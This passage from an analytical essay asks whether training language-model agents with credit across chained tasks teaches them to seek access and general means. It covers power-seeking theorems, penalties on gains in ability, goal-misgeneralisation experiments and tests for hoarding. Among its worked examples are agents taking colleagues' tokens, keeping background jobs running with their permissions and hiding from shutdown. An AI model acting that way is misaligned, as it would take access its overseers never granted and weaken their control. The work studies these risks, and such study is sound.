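where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. Rewards within an attempt carry a discount of their own, which the example below ignores. Training maximises the expected return at the very first step.

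With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.6, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Suppose an agent could spend its first attempt only looking around, and then be sure to succeed on the second. That plan is worth 0.6. If it tries to win every time, with a chance $p$ on each attempt, it can expect

$$p + 0.6\,p(1-p) + 0.36\,p(1-p)^2$$

This is below 0.6 when $p$ is less than about 40%. So wasting the first attempt brings a higher reward only on hard tasks, and the agent doesn't need to be told which tasks are hard.

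Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for long tasks. They used the small model Qwen3-4B for both and the same number of attempts in each training update. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

| Environment | First attempt, GiGPO | First attempt, LaMer | Within three, GiGPO | Within three, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
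| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as we would expect if it gave up early reward to do better later. In Sokoban, it did no worse on its first attempt. This also fits, because a Sokoban player can see the whole board, while the other two environments hide information that an early attempt can uncover. The LaMer agent also varied its actions more than the ordinary one. The lower first scores may be partly because LaMer's training divides its effort between first, second and third attempts.

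Among the values of $\gamma$ tested, about 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, where early information is presumably worth more. Short written reflections were the most useful thing to carry forward. Agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 74.4% for agents that also kept the full record and 69.5% for agents that kept only the record.

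Jiang and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with LaMer could learn from failure in new kinds of task. They trained it on four types of household chore in ALFWorld and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the agent with ordinary training. The LaMer agent still led by 10 points in Sokoban with the most boxes they tried, and by 5 points in MineSweeper with the most mines.

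In all these environments, the world resets before the next attempt, so a box the agent has pushed goes back to where it was. The agent can prepare for later attempts only by learning more, and knowing where the mines are on one board doesn't help on another.

*MAGE* rewards improvement between attempts, so the agent has even less reason to do well early. Its success rate rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3% in Sokoban, and from 66.4% to 100% in WebShop. These rates could not fall, because a task counts as solved once any attempt has succeeded. The comparison with ordinary GiGPO training, which ended at 71.9% in Sokoban and 79.7% in WebShop, is more informative.

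The same tests cast some doubt on the size of LaMer's advantage. In the MAGE team's runs, LaMer ended at 68.8% in Sokoban and 70.3% in WebShop, below GiGPO in both, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found it well ahead. Both teams used Qwen3-4B, but the MAGE team let the model reason at length before acting. Credit for later attempts evidently doesn't help under all conditions. MAGE did well on variants it had not trained on, scoring 96.1% in an altered WebShop against 68.8% for GiGPO.

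Giving agents an entirely different game is a more demanding test of whether they learn to explore. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and Blackjack, and tested it on two others: a maze in which the agent sees only the squares around it, and Mastermind, a code-guessing game. The agent played each game three times and kept the full transcript. The reward was the number of successes over the three plays, credited to everything the agent did.

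By the third play, this agent, based on Qwen3-8B, solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind codes. An agent trained on the same five games with a separate reward for each play solved 45% and 21%, and the original model solved 22% and 27%. In Mastermind, training with separate rewards left the model slightly worse at using its earlier tries, and training with credit across plays more than doubled its success rate. After failing a maze on the first try, the agent trained with credit across plays visited slightly more new squares on the second try than the agent trained with separate rewards (4.69 against 4.11).

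Lin and colleagues stress that they didn't instruct the agent to reflect on its failures. However, their system prompt does tell the agent that the task will stay the same across several plays and that it should use what it learned from earlier ones to succeed faster. The comparison between rewards still suggests that training made the agent better at this, but it can't show that the agent would have looked for the opportunity unprompted.

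### Earned, paid for or prompted

The experiments differ in what an agent can make, what it gives up to make it, and how much its designers had already decided.

| Method | What the agent carries forward | Extra credit for making it | What the designers asked for or built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Functions | A point when a later success uses one | Write general functions and reuse them |
| Chain bonus in the SAGE study | Functions | A point when both tasks succeed | The same |
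| Skill1 | Written advice | Doing better than the library's record | Write an entry after every attempt |
| Skill-α | Written advice | Improvement in another model's result | Editing is the writer's only job |
| LaMer | Record and reflections | Success on later attempts | Reflect after each failed attempt |
| Lin and colleagues' agent | Full transcript | Total successes over three plays | Use what earlier plays revealed |

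Evidence from LaMer and similar methods shows that agents have learned from outcomes to do worse now in order to do better later. By doing worse early, they gained information about the task they were working on. Skill-α supports a different part of the premise, that a model can learn from later results to make something useful for other tasks, but making it involved no sacrifice.

The case is much weaker for lasting tools. SAGE's agents wrote functions because the prompt and the imitation data had them do so, and the reward then explicitly favored reuse. When the team rewarded only success across the chain, the agent relied on its functions less. That result comes from one training run, in an environment where functions mostly save steps that the reward doesn't count, so it is poor evidence that outcome rewards could never teach an agent to build tools. But none of these studies shows an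 agent that started building tools on its own because doing so improved its results on later tasks.

A fairer test would let the agent decide whether to write functions. The prompt would mention that files persist but not suggest writing functions. Every step would slightly reduce the reward, and two training runs would differ only in whether the first task receives credit for the second. Such runs are slow because later tasks have to wait for earlier ones. Both the SAGE team and Jiang and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the time a round of attempts or a whole training run took.

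If a developer only wants test scripts in the repository, asking for them is easier than training an agent to discover their value. An agent trained on such requests could end up with the same habit as one that had discovered this for itself. The difference would matter on a task where the developer made no such request and the agent had to decide what was worth having.

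## From scripts to access: the value of general means

An agent that has learned to prepare for later tasks still has to choose what to prepare. In the ten-task repository, it could write the test script or ask for the broader token. The fourth premise is that varied tasks make general means, such as the token, more useful than specialized tools, such as the script.

### Built, granted and taken

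An agent builds a means when it makes one from files and programs it is already allowed to use, as with the test script. Someone with authority over a means can grant it to the agent, as the team would by approving the broader token. The agent takes a means when it obtains one that nobody with that authority agreed to give it, for instance by finding a colleague's token in an old configuration file and using it.

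Copying a script leaves no less of it for others, whereas money and computing time run out. Two people can hold the same access right, but teams still ration access because every extra holder is another way for it to leak. Anyone who can edit the repository can delete a script, but to withdraw a token, someone has to know that the agent holds it and cancel it at the service that issued it. A bad script mostly wastes the time of people who work in the repository, while a leaked token can harm people who have never heard of the agent, such as customers whose records the token opens.

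Many real cases are mixtures. Suppose the team gives the agent the test database's password to fix the date bug, and the agent saves it in a file for the other nine tasks. The agent built the file, and the team granted the password for only one task. Using it on later tasks therefore counts as taking access, unless the team meant the password to last. To be sure of ending that access, the team would have to change the password and give the new one to everyone else who uses the database.

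Or suppose the agent sets up a background job that rebuilds the test database every night. The job keeps using the team's computing time, and it may still run with the agent's permissions long after the task that justified them is finished, even though it looks like another script because the agent wrote it.

A request for broader permissions is easier to control than either of these, even though it sounds more ambitious. The agent gains no access just by asking, and the team can see the request, refuse it, or grant it and later revoke the permission in one place. This protection depends on somebody considering the request, and most of it is lost if a program approves every request automatically.

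Access can greatly expand what an agent can do next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this with empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens afterwards. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, agents doing administrative tasks for an online shop had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. Across 182 runs, typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (The true value can't be negative, but an estimate can.) WebArena gives no reward for logging in, so the measure detected the importance of access without relying on reward. But these tasks required the login, so the result isn't evidence that agents seek more access than they need.

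### A measure of usefulness for many goals

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence, whether or not the influence is useful for anything. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how well an agent could achieve a range of goals. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains the idea by imagining an agent that knows it will have a goal but doesn't yet know which. A person in that position would save money, make contacts and learn things that are likely to matter.

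Let $s$ be the agent's present state, $R$ a reward function that stands for one goal, and $D$ a probability distribution over such goals. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the largest total reward that any policy could expect from $s$ under that goal. Then

$$\text{POWER}_D(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a discount for each step the agent takes, separate from the cross-task factor $\gamma$. The expectation averages over the goals. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.

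Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move in one step to any of $k$ states, and stay in the best of them, has POWER $k/(k+1)$, the average of the highest of $k$ draws. This is 0.667 for two states, 0.900 for nine and 0.909 for ten. Each added option increases POWER by less than the one before, so an agent with wide access has little to gain from slightly wider access.

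POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Harris calculated it for every cell of several mazes. Junctions had about the same POWER as one another for a short-sighted agent, but for a far-sighted one, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle, from which the agent could reach everything fairly quickly. The closest equivalent in a workspace may be an administrator's account, which could matter little for the next task but a lot over the next fifty.

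### What cross-task credit rewards

The same kind of average appears when training credits an agent with the results of later tasks. Suppose the agent finishes its first task and leaves behind workspace $w$. The trainers then draw the next task $\tau$ with probability $P(\tau)$. Let $V_\tau(w)$ be the reward that the agent can expect on $\tau$ if it starts from $w$. Before anybody knows which task is coming, the expected reward on it is

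$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, V_\tau(w)$$

Cross-task credit gives the actions in the first task $R_1 + \gamma R_2$. For attempts that score $R_1$ and leave workspace $w$, this averages

$$R_1 + \gamma \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, V_\tau(w)$$

The sum is an average, over possible tasks, of how well the agent could do from its current workspace. If we replace tasks with goals and workspaces with states, it becomes the average used in POWER. The POWER formula also subtracts a reward and multiplies by a fraction, but this makes little difference here. A workspace earns no reward before the next task starts, and multiplying every value by the same fraction doesn't change their order. So when two ways of doing the first task score equally well, cross-task credit favours the one that leaves the workspace with more of something like POWER over the training tasks. With per-task reward, $\gamma$ is 0 and the sum disappears.

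I say "something like" POWER because POWER is defined for the best possible policy, whereas training rewards only what the current agent achieves. A token that the agent doesn't know how to use adds nothing to the sum. The range of goals is also much narrower, since it includes only the tasks the trainers chose.

The closest published formula comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They assume that an unknown second task starts in the state where the first one ended. They add a weighted version of the same sum to the agent's reward to discourage it from breaking things it might need later. Anticipatory planning for robots uses a similar sum of costs. These papers don't connect the sum to POWER or to what a language model learns from cross-task credit. That connection is an inference from the formulas, and the experiments on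 task chains didn't test it.

### Four possible next tasks

Suppose the next task is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and an agent in a clean workspace has a 0.4 chance of success on each. A special script raises the chance on task A to 0.9, while a broad credential raises it to 0.7 on all four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the choice depends on how likely each task is and how much the script or credential improves the chance of success on it.

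| Workspace | Task A | Each of the other three | Average, all equally likely | Average, A comes up 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.40 |
| With the script for A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.80 |
| With the broad credential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

The credential is the better choice when the tasks are equally likely, and the script is better when task A comes up 80% of the time. The two are equally good when task A comes up 60% of the time.

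Suppose that half of a training group writes the script, the other half obtains the credential, and everyone scores the same on the first task. With full cross-task credit, the script writers get an average advantage of +0.10 when task A comes next, and the credential holders get +0.15 when any other task follows. Over many groups, the credential holders' advantage averages about +0.09 if the tasks are equally likely and −0.05 if A comes up 80% of the time. So the same training method can teach either habit, depending on the mix of tasks.

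An agent could also write a script for each kind of task. Three scripts would raise the average by 0.375, more than the credential's 0.3. But if there were a hundred equally common kinds of task, each script would add only 0.005, and the agent would need sixty to match the credential. Variety therefore favours general means most when special tools take effort to make.

General means needn't be access, though. A good search tool or clear notes on how the repository works might also raise every task to 0.7, and would then be worth as much as the credential. The credential helps only if the trainers withheld something the tasks require. If every task comes with the access it needs, the credential's row in the table is 0.4 throughout. The inference that varied tasks favor general means is quite secure, but the further inference that they favor access holds only in some environments.

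The score also doesn't depend on how the agent got the credential. If the agent found it in somebody else's folder, its chance of success is still 0.7. Unless a grader checks for this and lowers the score, training reinforces taking access as much as being granted it.

A means can also be worth seeking on average but useless most of the time, like a token that only one task in ten needs. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals because a few goals account for the high average value. An agent could learn to ask for such a token every time if it must prepare before it knows the next task and is trained on the average result.

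### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the four-task example, the value of a means depends entirely on the tasks. POWER likewise depends on the goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. They reach more general conclusions by counting goals.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. A goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four, so most of these goals make it worthwhile to stay alive.

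The general theorem applies when the agent's options from one state include a copy of its options from a second, perhaps with the states relabelled. In that case, for any starting distribution of goals, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. A workspace with the broader token fits this pattern if the agent can still do everything it could do without the token. Turner and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most goals, and they apply this result to shutdown, which removes nearly every option. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

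Thorstad emphasizes this gap. The theorems concern staying active and keeping options open, and he argues that neither amounts to seizing resources from people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even remove options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Similarly, an agent that takes a colleague's token gains some options but may lose others that are easier to overlook, because its teammates may refuse to work with it again.

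He also argues that the number of bad rewards is a poor guide to how an agent will turn out, because developers don't pick rewards at random. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of helping an old lady, insulting her, mugging her and murdering her make something other than helping her the best choice, but this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to mug her.

Another of his examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals. Either a sensible agent would enter, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or it would see that these states are much alike, and counting them is little help in predicting what it will do.

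These objections are strong against the claim that nearly any advanced agent will seek power. They matter less to the fourth premise, which doesn't require counting all possible goals, because the probabilities $P(\tau)$ describe only the tasks a developer uses. A token that opens a thousand empty folders gives the agent a thousand new options but helps with none of these tasks, so cross-task credit doesn't reward getting it. The conclusion is therefore weaker than that claim. It covers only what training rewards, and developers can change that by changing the tasks or the access that comes with them.

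### From optimal agents to trained ones

The original theorems describe optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. A coding agent is far from optimal and usually sees only part of its workspace. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A training process that takes a reward function and produces an agent is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever the reward leads to the first set, swapping some of the reward's values leads to the second. If there are $n$ such swaps, and they never produce the same reward twice, at least $n$ times as many rewards lead to the second set as to the first.

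Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. Suppose a learning method can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the key's reward is higher than the sword's, the trained agent may stay in the first room. If the sword's reward is higher, it will leave to get the sword. But DQN, a weaker method, never finds its way out of the first room, so changing the reward can't make it leave. They infer that better training methods are more retargetable, and so produce agents with stronger tendencies to keep their options open.

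This answers the objection that no real agent is optimal, but other assumptions remain. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't apply to training that isn't retargetable, and that they aren't a cause for concern if the agent shares human interests. They also call it speculation that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals. The results also depend on which set of outcomes is larger. *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, has far more to see outside the first room than inside it. But in a repository where the agent can do almost every useful job with its narrow token, most outcomes don't need the broader token, so the counting favours leaving it alone.

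Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a different weakness, which is that training narrows the goals an agent might have. They consider every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

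Suppose such an agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or continue. Training never reached the states ahead, so we can swap their rewards without changing how well a goal fits the training behaviour. If a compatible goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting makes continuing best. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour continuing, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or at least 90% when $n = 9$.

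To turn this into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is a random draw from those compatible with its training. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, rewards that are never negative, and an agent that gives enough weight to distant rewards. The agent must also be unable to reach any state it saw in training from the new situation. They list all of these as simplifications for future work to relax.

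The assumptions of a random choice and a complete break from training are the hardest to accept for a coding agent. A language model begins reinforcement learning with many habits from human writing, which make some goals much more likely than others, and a new repository has much in common with the old ones. The proof is also about shutdown rather than access, and a similar proof for the token would have to show that many of the unfamiliar outcomes an agent might value are out of reach without it. The theorems make it plausible that many kinds of trained agents are drawn to useful options, but they don't give a probability that a particular agent will ask for the token.

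### Penalising gains in ability

If cross-task credit rewards gains in ability, an obvious remedy is to penalise them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could obtain for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

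$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that becoming more able costs as much as becoming less able. This may seem odd, since an agent that is better at other goals sounds harmless. But suppose that people are about to switch the agent off. Compared with doing nothing, hiding from them preserves all its abilities, so it counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to hide. The method is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the penalty on changes in both directions.

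In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the simplest version of the method failed a test with an off-switch because it compared abilities only one step ahead, and most of the benefit of disabling the switch came later.

To see how the penalty would affect getting tools, we can use the four tasks from the earlier example as the auxiliary goals and their chances of success as $Q$ values, and treat getting each means as a single action. If the agent does nothing, the $Q$ values total 1.6. The table uses a $\lambda$ of 0.67, the default in the grid-world experiments.

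| Means | Total change in ability | Penalty | Average gain on the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script for task A | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.125 |
| Broad credential | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Search tool that helps with everything | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.300 |

With full cross-task credit, the penalty outweighs the gain in all three rows, so training would discourage the agent from writing a useful script as well as from getting the credential. A smaller $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because when the four tasks are equally likely, the penalty and the gain are both proportional to the total change in ability. The gain exceeds the penalty for all three means if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and for none if it is above 0.4, so no value of $\lambda$ blocks the credential while permitting the search tool.

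The designer could do better by choosing auxiliary goals outside the agent's job, such as reading the payroll or sending email as somebody else. The credential might help with these, while the script and the search tool wouldn't. But then the designer has to anticipate the misuses, and the original method was attractive partly because random goals seemed to be enough.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues has nearly the opposite effect. In its basic form, it adds a reward for being able to do future tasks, so it would reward the agent for the script and even more for the credential. This can also give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reaches the person who would have eaten it, because some possible future tasks involve sushi. The formula includes only the agent's own ability, as *Be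 Considerate* (2021) notes, so the diner's loss doesn't reduce the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a cap. They compare the agent's state with the state that a default course of action, such as doing nothing, would have produced. When outcomes are certain, each future task counts at the lower of its values from those two states. The agent can lose reward by breaking things but can't earn any by becoming more capable than it would have been by default. When the values were calculated exactly, the agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without the cap and in none with the cap. When a neural network estimated the values, the cap reduced interference from an average of 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

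If we treat the numbers in the four-task example as guaranteed scores, the capped method assigns the same value, 0.4, to the clean workspace, the script and the credential. It therefore doesn't penalise useful tools, but it doesn't discourage the agent from collecting access either. If training also includes cross-task credit, the agent still has an incentive to get the credential.

The choice of comparison also affects whether the agent is penalized for leaving the background job running. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for starting the job, but after that, doing nothing leaves the job running and adds no penalty. Switching it off could bring a second penalty because it would reduce the agent's abilities. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar problem in an example where an agent leaves a door open and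 the wind breaks a vase. They recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

Neither method distinguishes a token the agent was granted from one it took, because both tokens give the agent the same abilities. The score has to reflect separately whether the team agreed to the agent having the token, for instance by failing any attempt that uses a credential nobody issued to the agent.

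## Habit, skill or goal: what is learned and whether it transfers

The fifth premise is that an agent that requested the broader token throughout its training will also request it in another team's repository, even where nobody rewards or allows it. Whether it does depends on what disposition the training produced, and several quite different dispositions would lead to the same behaviour over the ten tasks.

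### Three dispositions that look alike

A habit is a tendency to do something when a familiar cue appears. For example, an agent may have a habit of requesting an access token whenever it opens a repository.

Another agent might have learned the skill of estimating whether a tool or permission will save more effort than it requires. It gets only those that will, and its goal is something else, such as completing tasks or getting a high score.

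Training could also give an agent the goal of having resources such as scripts, credentials or computing time, whether or not it will use them, much as some people keep accumulating money when they have no use for more.

The break-even rule helps to separate these. An agent with the skill builds a tool if the expected saving over later tasks, $n(ps - m)$, exceeds the cost, $c$. Let $v$ be the price, in the same units, that an agent would pay just to have the tool. It then builds if

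$$n(ps - m) + v > c$$

A purely skilled investor has a $v$ of 0, and an agent with a habit doesn't make the comparison. A real agent may be a mixture, such as a good judge of investments that also has a small $v$.

### Five tests

Researchers could find out which disposition an agent has by changing one feature of the date-bug task at a time and checking whether the agent still prepares for later tasks.

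| Change | Habit | Skill | Goal of having means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team announces that this is the last task | Continues | Stops | Continues if the means is cheap |
| No later task will reuse the tool or token | Continues | Stops | Continues if the means is cheap |
| The agent already has more than it can use | Continues | Stops | Continues if the means is cheap |
| The cost rises | Continues until the usual steps no longer work | Stops once the cost exceeds the savings | Stops at a higher cost |
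| The team forbids it | Continues unless the ban changes the cue | Depends on what else the agent wants | Continues unless it cares more about obeying |

The first four changes each alter one term of the rule. On the last task, $n$ is 0, and if nothing will reuse the tool, $p$ is 0. When the agent already has plenty of tokens, $s$ is 0 because one more saves nothing.

In the earlier example, the script took 30 minutes to write and saved 4 minutes on each of nine later tasks, or 36 in total. A skilled agent would write it if that took 30 minutes, but not if it took 40. An agent that would also spend 20 minutes just to have the script ($v = 20$) would write it if that took less than 56 minutes. On the last task, neither agent would write the 30-minute script, because there are no later tasks to save time on and 20 minutes is less than 30. A last-task test that used only the script would miss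 a fairly strong taste for tools. The broader token takes one minute to request, so the second agent would request it even on the last task if it wants tokens as much as scripts. Last-task tests are therefore most sensitive when they use the tools or access that take the least time to get.

Announcing a last task works only if the agent believes the announcement and cares about nothing further ahead. In *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking*, Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world doesn't help it do that if the takeover would take longer than five minutes. But a beyond-episode reward seeker, which wants reward for every copy of the model, still has a reason to leave a script behind after its last task. If the team also promises to wipe the workspace and cancel the token, that reason disappears too.

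A habit and a goal of having tools and access can both persist through the first three changes. Unfamiliar surroundings distinguish them better. Suppose a new team grants access when somebody adds a line to a spreadsheet, a procedure the agent never saw in training. Nothing there would trigger a habit tied to the old request form. An agent that wants access for itself should work out what the spreadsheet is for and try to get a line added, whether or not it needs the access.

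The rule doesn't include permission. An agent that wants only to finish its tasks would find a forbidden token as useful as an allowed one, unless it expects a penalty or gives weight to the team's wishes. It could pass the first four tests and fail the fifth. To interpret a failure, researchers need to forbid the token both when it would help and when it wouldn't. An agent that takes it only when it would help has learned to invest but not to show restraint. One that takes it in both cases has a habit or wants tokens for their own sake.

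### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment on whether agents collect more means than they need uses a video-game agent rather than a language model. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues built a version of it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Each key it reaches goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. If it reaches a chest with a key in the inventory, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but nothing for collecting keys, so keys are useful only for opening chests.

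The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and an agent wasted nothing by picking up all the keys it saw. Langosco and colleagues normally trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. They then put the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display, leaving chests unopened. Collecting useless keys could only delay the reward, but the penalty for delay was small. Training discounted reward by 0.1% per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduced the value of a chest by about 10%.

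Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this happened partly because collecting keys is a more frequent goal for a learner than opening chests. In the training mazes, collecting keys also helped the agent open chests, so training did not correct it.

This rules out a skill of investing based on how many chests are left. It doesn't settle whether the agent had a habit of moving towards keys or wanted to have them. The inventory episodes point to a habit, because the agent chased pictures of keys it already had. But a system that wanted keys and misread the screen might do the same.

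Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to make a similar distinction. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal, and if it were following a fixed rule that turned each observation directly into a move. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that imitated a memorised route, and wandered when the starting point changed, that probability was 7%. They did not apply the method to keys and chests, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

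A trained agent may also have no single goal for such a method to find. The agents in these experiments had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, where an agent ran past a coin to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The estimate of future reward was highest at the wall, but in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

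The keys experiment measures actions, but it has no persistent workspace, since each episode starts in a new maze and the agent carries no keys over. Langosco and colleagues don't report what share of the useless keys the agent collected. They show that its average reward was much lower in the mazes with many keys than in training, but this would also happen if it played worse in unfamiliar mazes. The evidence for hoarding is their description of the agent's behaviour, which they say was consistent across several training runs.

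### How much surplus training has to include

If the agent hoarded because it had never seen a surplus, a few training mazes with too many keys might have prevented this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this in a simpler grid version. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their revealing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so a lower score on one kind can't be due to a lower maximum. They varied the share of revealing mazes in training from none to 10%, and added one comparison run with only revealing mazes.

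When mazes were drawn at random, the agent kept doing badly in the revealing mazes until they made up about 10% of training. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found a large improvement in CoinRun when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin.

A small share of revealing mazes may do little to discourage hoarding, because hoarding then barely lowers the average reward. If 1% of mazes are revealing and hoarding loses half the reward in those, it lowers average reward by only about 0.5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that range from 0 to 1. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the share of revealing cases is at most $\varepsilon$, then it can stop at an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The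 theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

An alternative is to train the agent on the mazes where its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best score exactly, their most flexible method worked well at every share above zero that they tried. Without that calculation, they had to estimate the best score using the highest score so far in each maze. In keys and chests, the same method then did worse than random selection. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate was too low and understated the agent's regret.

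Developers of coding agents would face the same difficulty, since nobody can calculate the best way to do ten maintenance tasks. If every agent they have trained gathers more access than it needs, they have no better result for comparison. They can still vary the tasks. Some could come with a working test script or all the access the agent could use, and others could be the last in their chain. Each needless request would have to lower the score, or the agent would have no reason to avoid it. The 10% figure comes from small mazes and may be far off for a language model, but a handful of such tasks among thousands would probably be too few.

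Varying the training conditions can also help agents in conditions outside the range covered in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of a CoinRun level later collected it wherever it was placed in the level.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so an agent may train first on long chains of tasks and later on short, separate ones. If the chains taught it the goal of gaining access, the later training might or might not remove that goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied a simple version of this problem with agents that learned one goal after another.

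Each agent learned to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each earlier step. All 108 agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for 3 million more. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, most of which it had never trained on, and recorded which one it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects.

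The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training never required them to choose. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, much as chess ratings rank players. For about 90% of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage never rewarded.

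To explain this, Brown and Young assume that an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features, and that training raises these only until the object's value reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features gains

$$\frac{T - V}{2}$$

where $T$ is the fixed level and $V$ is the object's value at the start of the stage. Suppose $T$ is 2 and an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

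| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

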